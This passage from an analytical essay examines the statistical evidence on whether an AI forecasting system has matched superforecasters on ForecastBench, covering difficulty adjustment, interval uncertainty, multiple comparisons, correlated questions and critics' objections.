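The regression assumes that the older model is equally skilled on both sets of questions. But its knowledge goes out of date, which makes the later questions look harder than they are and newer systems look better than they are. As Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*, ForecastBench limits this bias by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. Connecting 2024 with 2026 then requires a longer chain of overlapping models.

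More AI forecasts can't remove the uncertainty in the human baseline. In an August 2026 forum post, Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and published bootstrap intervals for the adjusted scores, but only 57 of the market questions that the 39 superforecasters answered had resolved.

| | Adjusted score on market questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
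| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

The two sets of questions are different, so we can roughly combine these intervals as if they were independent. Cassi leads by 0.005, with a 95% interval from a lead of 0.029 to a deficit of 0.020. That deficit is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market. Even if we knew Cassi's expected score exactly, the lead would still be uncertain by about ±0.017 because of the uncertainty in the human score.

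ForecastBench's published index from April 2026 also can't be compared with the one from August. ForecastBench adds the market's average loss back to each forecaster's adjusted score, then converts the resulting Brier score into an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The market's average loss rose by 37% between April and August as harder questions resolved, so the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The conversion keeps the order of forecasters on any one night, so it didn't put Cassi ahead.

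### The objections from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has criticised the comparison several times. Its commercial interest is a reason to check its arguments against the method, and some are stronger than others.

One concern is the number of attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The institute waits 50 days before adding a new system to the main leaderboard, which removes many early flukes but doesn't correct for the number of entries. The leaderboard's p-values compare one system at a time with the humans. If ten systems were all worse than the superforecasters and each test had an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at least one system would seem "indistinguishable" from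 them 89% of the time if the tests were independent. The shared human baseline makes the tests dependent, which lowers this figure, but the best of many entries still tends to look better than it is.

An early lead on the preliminary board can be short-lived. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one remained above them.

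Good Judgment also objects that the questions have changed. The difficulty adjustment reasonably accounts for differences in difficulty, though it adds uncertainty. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of easy and hard market questions, and correcting for the mix only moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. However, the adjustment's regression would count an advantage from practice as skill. Developers now know the data sources and templates behind the dataset questions and can train for them, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024.

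*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although research shows that they do better in teams. Parity on this benchmark therefore does not mean parity with the best superforecasters can do. But the median of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, so the humans did have some of the benefit of a group.

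The last objection is that AI systems may copy the market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and that 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Copying can greatly improve a weak system's rank, but it can't explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Dominus calculated that copying the price on the due date would have produced an index of 72.3 in August, below the superforecasters' 75.6 and Cassi's 76.6. Cassi's system may well start from the market price and adjust it. The superforecasters also saw a market price with each question, and some wrote that they had used it.

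### Does anyone beat the market?

Dominus argues that the market price is a better reference than the superforecasters, because an adjusted score below zero then means that a forecaster added information to the price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

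Without the correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to read these values uncorrected because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute named because it led a leaderboard based on much of the same data.

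The scores compare forecasters with the price on the due date, about ten days after the price shown in their instructions. Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the earlier price, which would have been an easier test. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the later one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084, so a forecaster could improve on the earlier price and still fail the test. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because systems on this leaderboard can search for current information.

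### Questions that resolve together

All these p-values are too small and the intervals too narrow if many questions depend on the same events. In the election example from Paleka and colleagues, one result decides 100 questions. Sequential methods don't solve this problem automatically. If each question multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.1 when one party wins and by 0.9 when the other does, a starting capital of 1 becomes either 13,781 or almost nothing. With even chances, the expected capital is about 6,890, far above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The gambler has to treat the election as a single bet, for example by averaging the 100 factors, which leaves a capital of 1.1 or 0.9.

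Weaker links between questions also matter. Questions about different share prices all depend partly on the stock market, and questions about different countries may depend on the same war. Dominus's bootstrap resamples questions one at a time, as if they were independent. If the superforecasters' adjusted scores on any two questions had a correlation of only 0.02, their 57 market questions would contain as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would be 46% wider and include zero. With the same correlation, their 521 dataset questions would contain as much information as about 46 independent ones.

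As with related series, an evaluator can resample whole groups of questions or treat each round as one observation. Neither method can measure how much the human score would vary between rounds, because the superforecasters have taken part in only one. All their forecasts date from the same day, so events in the following months may have made many of them more or less accurate together.

### New human forecasts

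The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs seasonal contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points in either direction. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.0 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 28.6, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The bots have probably closed much of the gap, but either side could still have a moderate lead.

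ForecastBench could get a more precise answer by giving superforecasters and AI systems the same new questions. The superforecasters' adjusted scores on single market questions have a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the differential between them and an AI system varied by the same amount, 250 independent questions would give a 95% interval of ±0.008, a third of the width of the present one. If the institute also chose the system and the test date in advance, it could use an ordinary interval for that test and a confidence sequence for the nightly updates.
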